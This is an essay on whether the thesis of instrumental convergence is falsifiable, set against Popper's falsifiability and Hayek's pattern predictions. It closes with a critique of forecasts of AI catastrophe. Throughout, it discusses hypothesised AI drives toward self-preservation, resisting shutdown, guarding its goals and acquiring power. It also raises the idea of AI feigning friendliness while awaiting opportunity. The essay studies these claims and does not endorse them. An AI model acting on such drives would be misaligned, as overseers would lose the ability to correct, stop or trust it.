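# Is instrumental convergence unfalsifiable? Pattern predictions and how little they forbid

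## Instrumental convergence and what it means for a prediction to forbid something

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as survival, resources and power. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow summarizes it in *Instrumental Convergence?* as the claim that a wide range of ends have common means. An agent here is anything that chooses its actions to achieve goals, whether a person, a firm or a computer program. Many arguments that advanced artificial intelligence could endanger humanity start from this thesis. Critics answer that forecasts based on it are unfalsifiable, a term that the philosopher Karl Popper popularized and that people now use for several different faults.

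### The thesis

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He predicted that such systems will try to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He also predicted that almost all of them will protect their utility function, the rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the system prefers.

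Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, supplied the wording that another philosopher, David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, still treats as a leading statement of the thesis. It speaks of final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake and not as a means to something else. Several things, Bostrom wrote, would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. (Thorstad pulls apart the two claims in that sentence, one about what would help and one about what agents will do.)

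Bostrom also held that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine's only goal might be to count the grains of sand on one island. Knowing that a system is intelligent would then not reveal its goal. Its designers might know the goal if they had succeeded in giving it the one they intended, and a machine copied from a human brain might keep the human's motives. For every other case, Bostrom offered the common means as a way to predict something about an agent whose goals nobody knows.

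Bostrom's example of filing a tax return, which he mentions in a footnote, shows how this works. A jazz drummer and a missionary have no ambitions in common and neither likes filing taxes, but both have reason to file, because the trouble that follows from not filing would interfere with both drumming and preaching. A stranger could predict that both will file without knowing their goals. Bostrom used the example to explain his discomfort with the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge that people don't need in order to file their taxes.

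Bostrom listed five convergent means, and attached exceptions to each:

- Self-preservation. An agent whose goal reaches into the future can usually do more for it by still being around. A program that can copy itself has less reason to protect any one copy.
- Goal-content integrity, or keeping one's present final goals. An agent that wants something else tomorrow will not work tomorrow for what it wants today. It might still adopt a new goal of honouring its promises, so that others will deal with it.
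- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning and more knowledge make for better decisions, though an agent with reliable expert advice to hand may not find them worth the cost.
- Technological perfection, meaning more efficient ways of turning what the agent has into what it values. New technology also costs something to obtain, to learn and to fit in with the old.
- Resource acquisition. With mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any goal. An agent that cannot gather them cheaply, or that arrives after its rivals have taken everything, may not bother.

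These exceptions are sensible, but each is also a reason why a failed prediction might not count against the thesis. Bostrom added that observers should expect to predict the means and not the particular actions. This makes the thesis close to what the economist Friedrich Hayek called pattern prediction, which is predicting the general kind of outcome without its particulars.

### How much a claim rules out

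In his 1934 book on the logic of scientific discovery, Popper used falsifiability to separate empirical science from everything else. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. "It will rain here tomorrow" is falsifiable because a dry day would contradict it, but no weather could contradict "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow." A claim can be falsifiable even if nobody has made the contradicting observation or expects to. Popper did not dismiss unfalsifiable claims as nonsense. Many are true, such as the theorems of arithmetic, but no observation bears on them.

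Some falsifiable claims forbid more than others. Popper called the set of possible observations that would contradict a claim its empirical content, and held that the more a claim forbids, the more information it carries about the world. One of his examples was the shape of planetary orbits. A circle can be drawn through any three points that are not on a straight line, so three such sightings of a planet can't show whether its orbit is circular. A fourth sighting off that circle would refute the hypothesis. An ellipse has five adjustable quantities (two for the position of its centre, two for its length and breadth, and one for its tilt), so five sightings fix it, and it takes a sixth to refute the hypothesis that the orbit is elliptical.

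A circle is a special kind of ellipse, so any set of sightings that contradicts "the orbit is an ellipse" also contradicts "the orbit is a circle". Some sightings contradict only the circle, which means the circle hypothesis has more content. The hypothesis was false, but Popper thought that the astronomer Johannes Kepler owed part of his success to starting with it, because it was easy to refute and he could then move on.

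The same counting works for forecasts about AI, at least in small examples. Suppose an agent can do or not do each of three things: gather resources, avoid shutdown, and guard its goals against change. That makes eight combinations, from doing none to doing all three.

| Forecast | Combinations forbidden | Combinations left open | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| It may do some of these | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| It will do at least one | 1 | 7 | about 0.19 |
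| It will do at least two | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| It will do all three | 7 | 1 | 3 |

The last column gives the eight combinations equal weight and shows the base-2 logarithm of eight divided by the number a forecast leaves open, so a forecast scores one bit each time it halves the possibilities. "It will do at least one" is a prediction, but it scores about a fifth of a bit because only an agent that did none of the three would contradict it.

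The weights change how many bits each forecast carries but not the order of the forecasts, since each one forbids everything that the forecast above it forbids and something more. Suppose people believed beforehand that a given program had a nine in ten chance of doing none of the three. "It will do at least one" would then rule out the outcome they expected, and would carry about 3.3 bits. Popper warned that putting all claims on one numerical scale of content always requires some arbitrary choice. Here the choice matters a good deal, because the same forecast can be bold to somebody who expects software to be inert and a platitude to somebody else.

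### Three complaints under one word

People who call a forecast unfalsifiable sometimes mean that nothing could refute it. This is true of "an advanced AI may seek power" and, less obviously, of "some AI system will one day seek power". Popper pointed out that no observation contradicts "there are white ravens", because nobody can search the whole world for all time. A prediction with no deadline is irrefutable for the same reason. It becomes possible to refute if it includes a date and specifies which systems it covers.

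At other times the complaint is that little could refute the forecast, as with "it will do at least one". This fault is milder but harder to argue about, because it comes in degrees and people disagree about how much a forecast must rule out.

A critic may also mean that nothing anyone can observe now would refute the forecast. Bostrom wrote mainly about superintelligent agents, which would be far better than any human at reasoning from ends to means, and no one can directly test a prediction about such agents until one exists. This is not a defect by Popper's standard, which requires that a claim be testable in principle, not that anyone has already tested it. A prediction of a solar eclipse in 2090 forbids a great deal, although no one can check it until then. But testability in principle is little help to people who must decide what to do about superintelligent agents before the first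 one arrives.

### Auxiliary assumptions and hedges

Even a claim with plenty of content can seldom be tested without added premises, called auxiliary assumptions. Popper's example is the law that a thread breaks when its load exceeds its strength. The law predicts that a particular thread will break only if we add that the thread can bear one pound and that the weight on it is two. If the thread holds, the law may be false, or the scales may be wrong. More generally, if a theory T and auxiliary assumptions A together imply a prediction P, and P turns out false, then at least one of T and A is false, but logic alone doesn't determine which.

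Instrumental convergence needs several added assumptions to predict what a particular system will do. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argued that an agent whose goal is to play good chess should try to keep itself from being turned off, since it can't play chess once it is off. Yet users can close ordinary chess programs without resistance, and hardly anyone takes this for a refutation. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goals have no meaning outside its search space, the positions and moves that it examines. To predict resistance, one has to assume that the program somehow represents the off switch and can act on it.

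The thesis also assumes that the system has goals at all. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, note this assumption and suggest that it may deserve more scrutiny. The system may also have competing goals. Thorstad, for example, has many uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Omohundro's definition of a drive adds the premise that nobody has explicitly counteracted it. So when an AI system accepts shutdown without resisting, a defender of the thesis has at least four ways to explain this without giving up the thesis.

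This can be legitimate. Physicists often blame their instruments, and are often right. To distinguish repair from evasion, Popper required a new auxiliary assumption to make the whole theory forbid more than it did before. Suppose a defender says the chess program was docile because it didn't know about the off switch, and predicts that a similar program that knows about the switch and can protect it will resist. That prediction puts the thesis at greater risk. A defender who instead says that something in the program's design must have counteracted the drive, but can suggest no way to find out whether it did, only shields the thesis from the evidence.

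The hedges in the thesis cause a different problem, because Bostrom gives no numbers for "wide range", "likely" or "many". Bales and colleagues explain that the phrase "wide variety" allows for goals that resources and influence do less to advance, such as the goal of doing nothing. But a claim about most agents, unlike a claim about all of them, is not refuted by a single counterexample.

Popper ran into the same problem with coins. No finite run of tosses strictly contradicts the claim that a coin has an even chance of landing heads. Even twenty heads in a row would be possible, with a probability of about one in a million. Scientists abandon such claims anyway, and Popper argued that they can do so by deciding to treat extremely improbable results as ruled out, provided others can reproduce them. Refuting a claim about what "tends to" happen is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends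 on a decision about how improbable a result must be to refute the claim.

How strongly a result counts against the claim depends on the missing numbers. Suppose that researchers pick ten AI systems at random from those that meet all the auxiliary assumptions, give each a chance to avoid shutdown, and find that none of them takes it. If "many intelligent agents" means four in five, the probability of that result was 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million, which is very strong evidence against the claim. If it means one in ten, the probability was 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, and the evidence against the claim is weak. A defender who chooses a reading only after seeing the result can always pick one that the result doesn't refute.

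Critics say that forecasts based on instrumental convergence fit anything an AI system does, because believers can count power-seeking as confirmation and explain good behaviour as the result of safeguards, limited ability, or the system waiting for a better opportunity. If the critics are right, these forecasts forbid almost nothing, and the lack of contradicting observations so far is no reason to believe them.

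## Popper's objection to theories that forbid little, and Hayek's defence of pattern predictions

Popper arrived at his standard through a similar complaint, that some theories fit whatever happens. In a 1953 lecture that became the first chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), he recalled discussing Einstein's relativity, Marx's theory of history, Freud's psychoanalysis and Alfred Adler's "individual psychology" with fellow students in Vienna in 1919. He became uneasy about the theories of Marx, Freud and Adler because their admirers found confirmation everywhere. A Marxist could find it on every page of a newspaper, and even in what the paper left out. Popper's unease didn't come from thinking these theories were wrong, and few in his circle believed that Einstein was right either.

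### A psychology that fitted every case

While helping at clinics that Adler had set up for children in working-class districts, Popper told him about a case that didn't seem to fit Adler's theory, which traces behaviour to feelings of inferiority. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that it was presumably now thousand-and-one-fold. If Adler had fitted every earlier case to the theory in the same way, those cases showed only that he could always make a case fit the theory.

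Popper imagines one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. An Adlerian can say that both men felt inferior, and that the murderer needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the rescuer that he dared to attempt a rescue. A Freudian can say that the murderer suffered from repression and that the rescuer had achieved sublimation, the redirection of a forbidden drive to a worthy purpose. Popper found that he could interpret every human behaviour he could think of in terms of either theory.

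There is nothing wrong with one theory explaining opposite results. Physics explains why a stone sinks and a cork floats, but it does so by their density, which anyone can measure beforehand to predict which will float. The Adlerian identifies nothing that an onlooker could have checked about the two men on the bank to predict which would kill and which would rescue. If Adler had said that people with strong feelings of inferiority, as measured by some agreed questionnaire, never risk their lives for strangers, a rescuer with a high score could have refuted him.

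Einstein had taken that kind of risk. His theory implied that the sun's gravity bends passing starlight, so stars near the sun's edge should appear slightly out of place, by about 1.75 seconds of arc. Most people expected no shift, though Popper noted that classical physics predicts about half that shift if light consists of particles that gravity attracts. Stars that close to the sun are normally invisible, but Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed some during the eclipse of May 1919. The measurements could have contradicted Einstein's theory, but they came out near his figure. Popper concluded that confirmations are easy to find for nearly any theory, and that they should count only when someone who didn't know the theory would have expected something else.

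This is why Popper valued bold claims. A bold claim can go wrong in many ways, so we learn something if it survives and something definite if it fails. He thought that much of what Freud and Adler said was important and might one day become part of a testable psychology, as some ancient myths had developed into scientific theories. But he objected to the claim that clinical observations supported their theories.

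The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum later objected that Popper had misjudged Freud, who did make claims that a patient's case could contradict. Freud held that paranoia grows out of repressed homosexual wishes, so the imagined persecutor should be of the patient's own sex. In 1915 he published a paper about a woman who believed a man was persecuting her, and admitted that the case seemed to contradict his theory. At a second interview he learned about an older woman at the patient's workplace, decided that she had been the original persecutor, and kept the theory. Freud's theory did forbid a persecutor of the opposite sex, but the way he reconciled it with this case looks suspicious.

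### Rescuing a theory after the fact

In Popper's account, Marx's theory of history began as a testable theory with predictions about the coming revolution. When these failed, Marx's followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. Popper called this a "conventionalist stratagem". He wrote that any theory can be rescued this way, but that the rescue destroys or at least lowers the theory's scientific standing. Astrologers have less need of it because they make their prophecies so vague from the start that hardly anything could contradict them.

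Popper's rule that a new assumption must make the whole theory forbid more than before still allows theories to be repaired. In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was not following the path Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course, and calculated where it must be. In 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, and Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, close to the sun. Nobody could confirm its existence, and Einstein's theory eventually explained Mercury's orbit without it. Both proposals were acceptable under Popper's rule because they gave astronomers something to look for. If Le Verrier had instead proposed a planet that no telescope could ever detect, he would have reconciled Newton's theory with Mercury's orbit without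 risking refutation or learning anything.

### An almost empty principle that Popper kept

Popper was more lenient about the social sciences, where he recommended what he called situational analysis. The investigator explains an action by describing the person's situation, including their aims and information, and showing that the action suited it. If a pedestrian zigzags across a busy street, the investigator's model includes the parked cars, the traffic and the pedestrian's wish to reach the other side. To derive the zigzag from this model, the investigator must also assume that people act appropriately to their situation. Popper called this assumption the rationality principle, and in a 1967 paper he described it as almost empty.

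How empty the principle is depends on what "situation" means. If it includes whatever the person believes and wants, however mistaken, then even a madman acts appropriately to his situation, and it is hard to imagine an action that would break the principle. The principle is plainly false if "situation" means the real one, as in Popper's own example of a flustered driver who keeps trying to park where there is no space. Popper still advised social scientists to keep the principle. When an explanation fails, he said, they should revise their model of the situation, because they will learn more from that than from concluding that people are sometimes irrational.

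That seems to always permit the kind of rescue Popper condemned in the Marxists. Telles (2024), in *Friedrich A. Hayek, Karl R. Popper, and the Epistemic Role of Fallible Knowledge*, recounts the resulting dispute. The economist D. Wade Hands distinguished two Poppers: "Popper N", who demands refutable conjectures in natural science, and "Popper S", who recommends situational analysis in social science. The historian of economics Bruce Caldwell replied that both are forms of critical rationalism, Popper's general policy of keeping every claim open to criticism. Caldwell's answer works only if the model of the situation can itself be refuted. If an investigator says beforehand what the pedestrian can see and where he wants to go, the almost empty principle yields a forecast that could fail. If the investigator instead infers the pedestrian's aims from the route he took, any route would have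 fit the model.

### Darwinism as a "metaphysical research programme"

In his intellectual autobiography, *Unended Quest*, Popper applied his standard to Darwinism, a theory he greatly admired, and concluded that it is not a testable scientific theory. He called it a "metaphysical research programme", meaning a framework within which scientists can build testable theories.

Popper began with what looks like Darwinism's main prediction, that wherever living things reproduce with small inherited variations, selection will in time produce a rich variety of forms. He imagined explorers finding only three species of bacteria on Mars. Nobody would give up Darwinism, he said. Biologists would say that only these three, among many mutants, were well enough adjusted to survive, and they would say the same if there were only one species. The theory therefore predicts variety only "under favourable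 conditions", and Popper thought it hardly possible to say in general what those conditions are, except that variety emerges when they hold.

Popper's complaint about adaptation was similar. If biologists define fitness by actual survival, then saying that living species are adapted to their surroundings is nearly the same as saying that the survivors have survived. The only real prediction he could find in the theory was that evolution proceeds by small steps, so any large change must have had intermediate stages.

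Popper still called the theory invaluable. For instance, it had guided research on how bacteria adapt to penicillin by suggesting that there was a mechanism to look for and what kind it was. He meant "metaphysical" as a judgement about testability, not as an insult.

In 1978 Popper took part of it back. *Karl Popper on the scientific status of Darwin's theory of evolution* (Matt, 2010) reprints a passage from *Dialectica* in which he says that he has changed his mind about the theory's "testability and logical status" and calls this a recantation, though he still believes natural selection works as a research programme. Popper's main example was the peacock's tail. Someone might claim that every organ and every kind of animal behaviour evolved by natural selection because it was useful. Popper now said that this claim is testable and false, because a tail like the peacock's does nothing for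 survival and Darwin had to explain it by the preferences of peahens. A defender could stretch "useful" to cover the tail, but would then be close to making the theory true by definition.

Elgin and Sober argue in *Popper's Shifting Appraisal of Evolutionary Theory* (2017) that Popper did not change his mind about the substance of his original claim, whatever he thought he was doing. Much supports this reading. Popper now accepted one version of the theory of natural selection as testable but immediately declared it refuted, and he still recommended the rest as a research programme. He had also considered the peacock before. An endnote in his autobiography describes its tail as a falsifying instance that Darwin's theory of sexual selection was partly meant to explain, which is odd in a chapter that calls natural selection untestable. The recantation did bring out that "natural selection"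 names several claims, some sweeping and easy to refute, others cautious enough to guide biologists' research without predicting what they will find.

### Hayek's rug

Hayek defended theories of this cautious kind in "The Theory of Complex Phenomena", an essay published in 1964 in a volume honouring Popper. The two were close friends, and Popper had dedicated *Conjectures and Refutations* to Hayek. Hayek was not defending the evasions that had annoyed Popper in Vienna. Birner (2002), in *The Mind-Body Problem and Social Evolution*, points out that Hayek remembered similar experiences with Marxists and psychoanalysts. Birner also quotes a book Hayek first published in 1929, five years before Popper's first book, in which Hayek says that statistics can verify a theory only in a negative sense. Historians disagree about how much Hayek later took from Popper, but in the essay he accepts Popper's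 view that a theory's content lies in what it forbids.

Hayek argued that a prediction can leave out nearly all the details and still be wrong. Suppose he tells a visitor that the rug in his study has a pattern of diamonds and meanders. He has not described the colours, sizes or arrangement, but a plain or flowered rug would contradict him. Physical scientists make such predictions too. A mineralogist may say only that the crystals of a certain mineral are hexagonal, and an astronomer only that a body moving in another's gravity will follow one of the conic sections, the family of curves that includes ellipses and hyperbolas. A sixth sighting could refute the astronomer, as with the ellipse.

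Physicists can usually go on to fill in the details, but Hayek was concerned with fields where nobody can. He compared a theory to an equation whose symbols are blanks to be filled in with values. The equation y = a + bx, for example, describes a straight line, but someone who doesn't know a and b can't say which line. It still forbids something, because although any two points at different values of x fit it, a third point off the line through them contradicts it. Hayek thought that in many fields a theory will have to stay "algebraic" in this way, because scientists will never find out the values.

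Hayek's reason was complexity, by which he meant the number of separate variables a model needs to reproduce the characteristic pattern of the thing it describes. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), he borrowed the mathematician Warren Weaver's distinction between unorganized and organized complexity. Where complexity is unorganized, scientists can make up for their ignorance of the individual parts, however many there are, with statistics about how often various properties occur. In an organized system such as a market, the result also depends on how the parts are connected, which averages don't capture. Prices depend on facts scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. Economists can write equations for those prices, but Vilfredo Pareto, who helped to found that branch of economics, thought it absurd to suppose that anyone could collect all the data.

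Hayek acknowledged in the 1964 essay that an algebraic theory has "small empirical content" in Popper's sense. It is compatible with a wide range of events, so the chance of refuting it is small. He agreed that scientists should make their theories as falsifiable as they can, but argued that science also has to advance into complex subjects, where falsifiability necessarily falls. He called this "the price we have to pay". He thought the alternative was to leave those subjects alone or to pretend to an exactness that nobody could deliver.

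That argument justifies accepting a theory with little content when nothing better is available, but it does not show that the theory is true. The complexity of a subject excuses bad theories as well as good ones for forbidding little, and Hayek acknowledged in his Nobel lecture that it also makes bad theories hard to eliminate.

### Winged foals

Hayek's best example was evolution by natural selection. He described its basic claim as being that reproduction with inherited variations, and competition among the variants, will in time produce a great variety of structures adapted to their environment and to one another. He distinguished this claim from accounts of how particular species evolved. If humans and apes turned out to have no recent common ancestor and to have come to resemble each other from very different beginnings, biologists would have to correct one application of the theory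 but could keep the theory itself.

Hayek gave two examples of what would count against the theory. One was horses suddenly beginning to bear foals with wings. The other was puppies eventually being born without a hind paw after people had cut off that paw in each generation of a line of dogs. He granted that the theory permits a great deal, but he thought that people underrate how much it prohibits because their imagination is limited and they don't think of the countless conceivable animals it rules out.

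A theory can exclude endlessly many things and still have little content, though. The forecast that tomorrow's post will not include a unicorn excludes unicorns of every size and colour, but nobody learns anything from it. Popper's test was whether a theory forbids something that people would otherwise have expected, and nobody expected horses to bear winged foals. Hayek conceded that common sense may already lead people not to expect anything very different from what they know. But he argued that common sense can't show them where the limit lies, whereas they can use the theory, at least in principle, to answer any specific question about what is possible.

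The dogs are the better example because many intelligent people once believed that animals pass on characteristics acquired during their lives. In the 1880s the biologist August Weismann cut the tails off mice for five generations and examined 901 of their young. None had a shortened tail. A tailless litter would have refuted a later and more specific account of heredity, not Darwin's theory of variation and selection. Darwin himself allowed for some inheritance of acquired characteristics, and variation and selection could go on if it occurred. The ban on winged foals likewise comes from the premise that inherited changes are small, which is what Popper meant by gradualness. Most of what Hayek's grand pattern forbids follows from detailed premises about heredity that biologists have added to it.

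### The ball game and the wage rise

In his Nobel lecture, Hayek gave the example of a ball game between a few players of roughly equal skill. If scientists knew each player's attention, perceptions, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment, they could probably predict the result. They can't find these things out, so they can't predict the result scientifically. But a spectator who knows the rules of various games will soon recognize which one is being played, and then know what kinds of action to expect and not to expect.

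A football match illustrates how much a pattern can exclude. Someone who recognizes the game expects that no player except a goalkeeper will run with the ball in their hands, although all of them are physically able to. But the spectator has to work out which game it is by watching. If a player picks up the ball and runs, and the spectator decides that the game must have been rugby all along, the spectator's predictions can't fail. Knowing the rules gives the spectator a testable prediction only after they have named the game and are prepared to be wrong about it.

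Hayek's economic example was a theory of unemployment. He held that widespread unemployment arises when the distribution of demand among goods doesn't match the distribution of labour and other resources among the industries that produce them, usually because monopolies or governments have distorted relative prices and wages. He admitted that no one could calculate the prices and wages needed to correct this. He still called the theory empirical because it "might be proved false", for example if the money supply stayed constant and a general increase of wages did not lead to unemployment.

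The clause about the money supply is legitimate because Hayek stated it in advance and economists can measure the money supply without first looking at unemployment. By contrast, nobody could recognize the "favourable conditions" in Popper's account of Darwinism except by the variety they were supposed to explain. But Hayek's clause removes most of the occasions on which his theory could fail. He complained in the lecture that governments kept adding money to the economy, and whenever they did, wages could rise without unemployment and without refuting the theory.

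Even a constant money supply may not be enough. Suppose that employers can spend 500 million pounds a year on wages because a money stock of 100 million passes through their hands five times. They can employ 50,000 people at 10,000 pounds each. If wages rise by a tenth and spending stays the same, they can employ only about 45,500, as Hayek would expect. But if the same money also begins to circulate a tenth faster, employers have 550 million to spend and can still employ all 50,000 at the higher wage.

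One economist could take this as the refutation that Hayek described. Another could reply that Hayek must have meant constant total spending. That reply would have been fine if Hayek had made it beforehand, since people can estimate how fast money circulates, but making it afterwards would be a rescue of the prediction. Another rescue would be to suggest that output per worker had risen. Hayek also gave no deadline for the unemployment to appear.

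A more basic problem with the example is that it doesn't test the theory's main claim. The theory concerns *relative* prices and wages, and the mismatch between what people want to buy and where workers are employed, but the observation Hayek offered as a refutation is a *general* rise in wages. If every wage rose by a tenth, no trade's pay would change relative to any other's. Labour would become more expensive compared with other things, so the example has some relevance, but the claim about mismatch between industries could be true whatever the result. Later in the same lecture, Hayek said that economists cannot statistically test the claim that departures from the equilibrium pattern of prices and wages prevent some goods and services from finding buyers. The wage example is therefore a logically possible refutation, despite its qualifying clause, of something close to Hayek's theory,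 but it leaves the part that was distinctively his almost unexposed to refutation.

Hayek was also confident because the steps of his argument rest on everyday experience, and he thought few people who followed them would dispute them. He preferred this "true but imperfect knowledge" to exact knowledge that was probably false. That preference is reasonable, but without a test it is hard to know whether the imperfect knowledge is true. Adler had also relied on experience, and the rival theory, which tied employment to total demand, had strong quantitative evidence behind it, as Hayek acknowledged.

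### Missing data and missing theory

The wage example is difficult partly because Hayek's explanation of why predictions stay vague covers only one kind of ignorance. Scheall, in *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, calls it the data problem, where scientists know which variables matter but can't find out their values. He adds the theory problem, where the scientists' model leaves out some of the variables or gets the connections between them wrong, so that even complete measurements would not produce a precise prediction. In Hayek's ball game, someone has a data problem if they know that the players' lungs matter but can't measure them, and a theory problem if they have never thought about the wind.

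Scheall puts predictions on a scale from 0 to 1. A prediction at 1 excludes every possible event but one, and a prediction at 0 excludes nothing. A complete theory with no data gives what he calls a mere pattern prediction, somewhere in between. Take away one of the theory's variables and part of the pattern goes with it, so the result is a partial pattern prediction. If enough variables are missing, the theory forbids nothing at all. He doesn't claim to be able to measure any of this. Some variables matter more than others, and in general there is no way to say whether a fuller theory with fewer data excludes more than a thinner theory with more. (He is pleased to note that this makes his own account of prediction a pattern prediction in Hayek's sense.)

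A forecaster with only a data problem can list every condition on which the prediction depends. The list may be long and hard to check, but it is finite, and a forecaster who has checked all of it and still sees the wrong outcome can't blame an unmet condition. A forecaster with a theory problem has to write "other things being equal" without knowing what the other things are, and can always suggest one more after a failure. Scheall thinks economists commonly have both problems, but he also concedes that every science has both to some extent, so complexity is not a complete excuse for any of them.

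Hayek insisted that pattern predictions are falsifiable. On Scheall's reading, a pattern prediction is falsifiable if it excludes at least some events, perhaps only one, and if observing an excluded event would count as a falsification. Scheall acknowledges that this might seem to contradict Hayek's view that nobody can have the knowledge needed for a conclusive refutation, but he replies that no sensible philosophy of science demands one. Popper himself wrote that a defender can always question the experiment or promise that the discrepancy will disappear.

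This clears Hayek of inconsistency, but only by a very low standard, under which a forecast that permits a thousand outcomes and excludes one counts as falsifiable. Scheall has shown that Hayek could properly call pattern predictions falsifiable, but Hayek's critics could accept that and still say that many of them are nearly worthless.

*Hayek's The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, an introduction to a reprint of the 1964 essay, doubts that complex subjects require lower standards. Its example is chaos theory, which deals with systems in which two nearly identical starting points soon lead to very different results. Nobody can predict such a system's exact state far ahead, but a scientist can predict where orderly behaviour will give way to disorder and test that prediction as strictly as Popper required. In many systems, the approach to chaos involves a cycle that repeatedly doubles in length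 as some control, such as heat, increases. Each doubling takes a smaller increase than the one before, by a factor that approaches 4.669. Theorists can predict that number to several decimal places even when they can't predict what the system will be doing in an hour.

So a prediction can leave out the details of individual events and still be exact about the pattern. This may not be possible in every field. Chaos theorists know the mathematical form of their equations, whereas Hayek had no comparable description of a labour market. Still, his phrase about the price of complexity makes the loss of content sound more uniform than it is. Scientists can sometimes recover much of that content by finding a better quantity to predict.

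### What Popper replied

Popper seems to have left no detailed answer to Hayek's essay. He came closest in the chapter on Darwinism in *Unended Quest*, which he wrote several years later. He says there that Darwinism "almost predicts" a great variety of forms of life, and cites Hayek in an endnote. Hayek's basic claim about evolution was that it produces a great variety of structures, so Popper's example of the three species of Martian bacteria works as a reply to him, whether or not Popper meant it as one. Hayek had said that variety will appear "in the course of time", and the example shows how easily a biologist could excuse its absence.

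The same endnote cites Hayek's page for the "irrefutability" of Darwinism. This is strange, because Hayek's essay says that the theory rules out some courses of events and can be falsified. Popper may have been thinking of Hayek's admission that the theory permits a very wide range of events, but he didn't explain why he left out the foals and the dogs, Hayek's examples of what it rules out.

Another endnote refers to Hayek's distinction between explaining the principle on which something works and explaining it in detail. Popper accepted the distinction and agreed that Darwinism explains evolutionary changes "in principle", but said this is very different from what people demand in physics, where astronomers can explain a particular eclipse by predicting it. The two friends described the theory in much the same way. Hayek thought that an explanation in principle was often the best science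 could hope for and that it counted as science. Popper did not call Darwinism science, at least until 1978, though he warmly recommended it as a research programme.

### When a pattern prediction is worth having

A person deciding whether to rely on a pattern prediction can set aside the argument about the word "science", but the examples suggest two conditions that the forecaster has to meet. The first is to state beforehand the circumstances in which the prediction applies, in terms that other people can check without looking at the outcome. Hayek's visitor knew which room to enter, but nobody could know whether conditions on Mars had been "favourable" except by counting the species. The second is to name outcomes that the prediction excludes. Popper demanded this of the psychoanalysts in a footnote to his lecture, where he said that the parties must agree in advance which observations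 would refute the theory. The prediction is worth more if somebody expected one of the excluded outcomes.

Popper warns in the same footnote that even a clear prediction can mislead. He called the influence of a prediction on the event predicted the "Oedipus effect", after the oracle whose prophecy led Oedipus to kill his father. An analyst's expectations may affect what a patient says, and the patient's words may then seem to confirm the analyst's theory. To learn anything from the result, an investigator has to ask whether it would have happened without the prediction.

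A 1943 experiment by Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück meets both conditions, in the field where Popper had found so little to test. When a virus attacks a culture of bacteria, a few survive and pass on their resistance. Some biologists thought that contact with the virus made them resistant. A Darwinian would expect the resistance to have arisen earlier, by chance mutation, so that the virus merely killed the rest. Luria and Delbrück grew many separate cultures, exposed each to the virus and counted the resistant colonies. If contact caused the resistance, every bacterium would have the same small chance of acquiring it, and the variance of the counts would be about equal to their average. If mutations came earlier, the counts should vary much more, because a mutation early in a culture's growth would leave many resistant descendants and a late one only a few. In one batch of 20 cultures,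 the average was about 11 resistant colonies and the variance was more than sixty times that. Eleven cultures had none and one had 107, though no one could have predicted which culture that would be.

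## The critics' view: forecasts of power-seeking fit whatever happens

Critics of the case for AI catastrophe say its defenders have never offered a test like Luria and Delbrück's. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, say this of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

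The three critics run Mechanize, a company that hopes eventually to automate all economically valuable work. People who accept the book's argument want efforts like this stopped. When Vasco Grilo reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, a reader said the company's business made it hard to believe that Barnett and his colleagues were arguing in good faith. Barnett answered that he had been arguing against claims of AI risk since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start a company. Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky earns his living from the opposite opinion, but neither side's financial interests determine whether the charge is right.

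### The argument of the essay

Barnett and colleagues agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. They ask for a theory of how training shapes AI systems that also predicts something about existing systems. They write that a theory with "no testable predictions about earlier systems" is "functionally unfalsifiable". The word "functionally" is needed because the book's forecast can be tested in principle, but too late to help anyone decide whether to build the superintelligence.

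Barnett and colleagues also point out that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that its training didn't cover, and give it new tools and powers. These users rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone, the behaviour that Barnett and colleagues think the book's theory "would most naturally predict". Yudkowsky and Soares reply that language models, the programs behind chatbots, are noisy evidence about their own motives because companies repeatedly train them to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues say one could dismiss anyone's good behaviour this way, even that of a coworker who brings in homemade cookies.

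Barnett and colleagues' last argument is that Yudkowsky and Soares, who were writing about AI risk well before language models appeared, foresaw neither these models nor how easily developers would get such capable ones to behave in a friendly way. The two men, they say, later claimed that their theories had allowed for both. Barnett and colleagues think it makes no difference whether the two reinterpreted old claims or had made claims too vague to be proved wrong.

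Popper would have disagreed, because he would have called only vague claims, like the astrologers', unfalsifiable. He would have said that claims reinterpreted to fit the evidence, like the Marxists', had been refuted. The essay doesn't quote any earlier predictions by Yudkowsky or Soares, so a reader can't tell whether they made vague predictions or reinterpreted failed ones.

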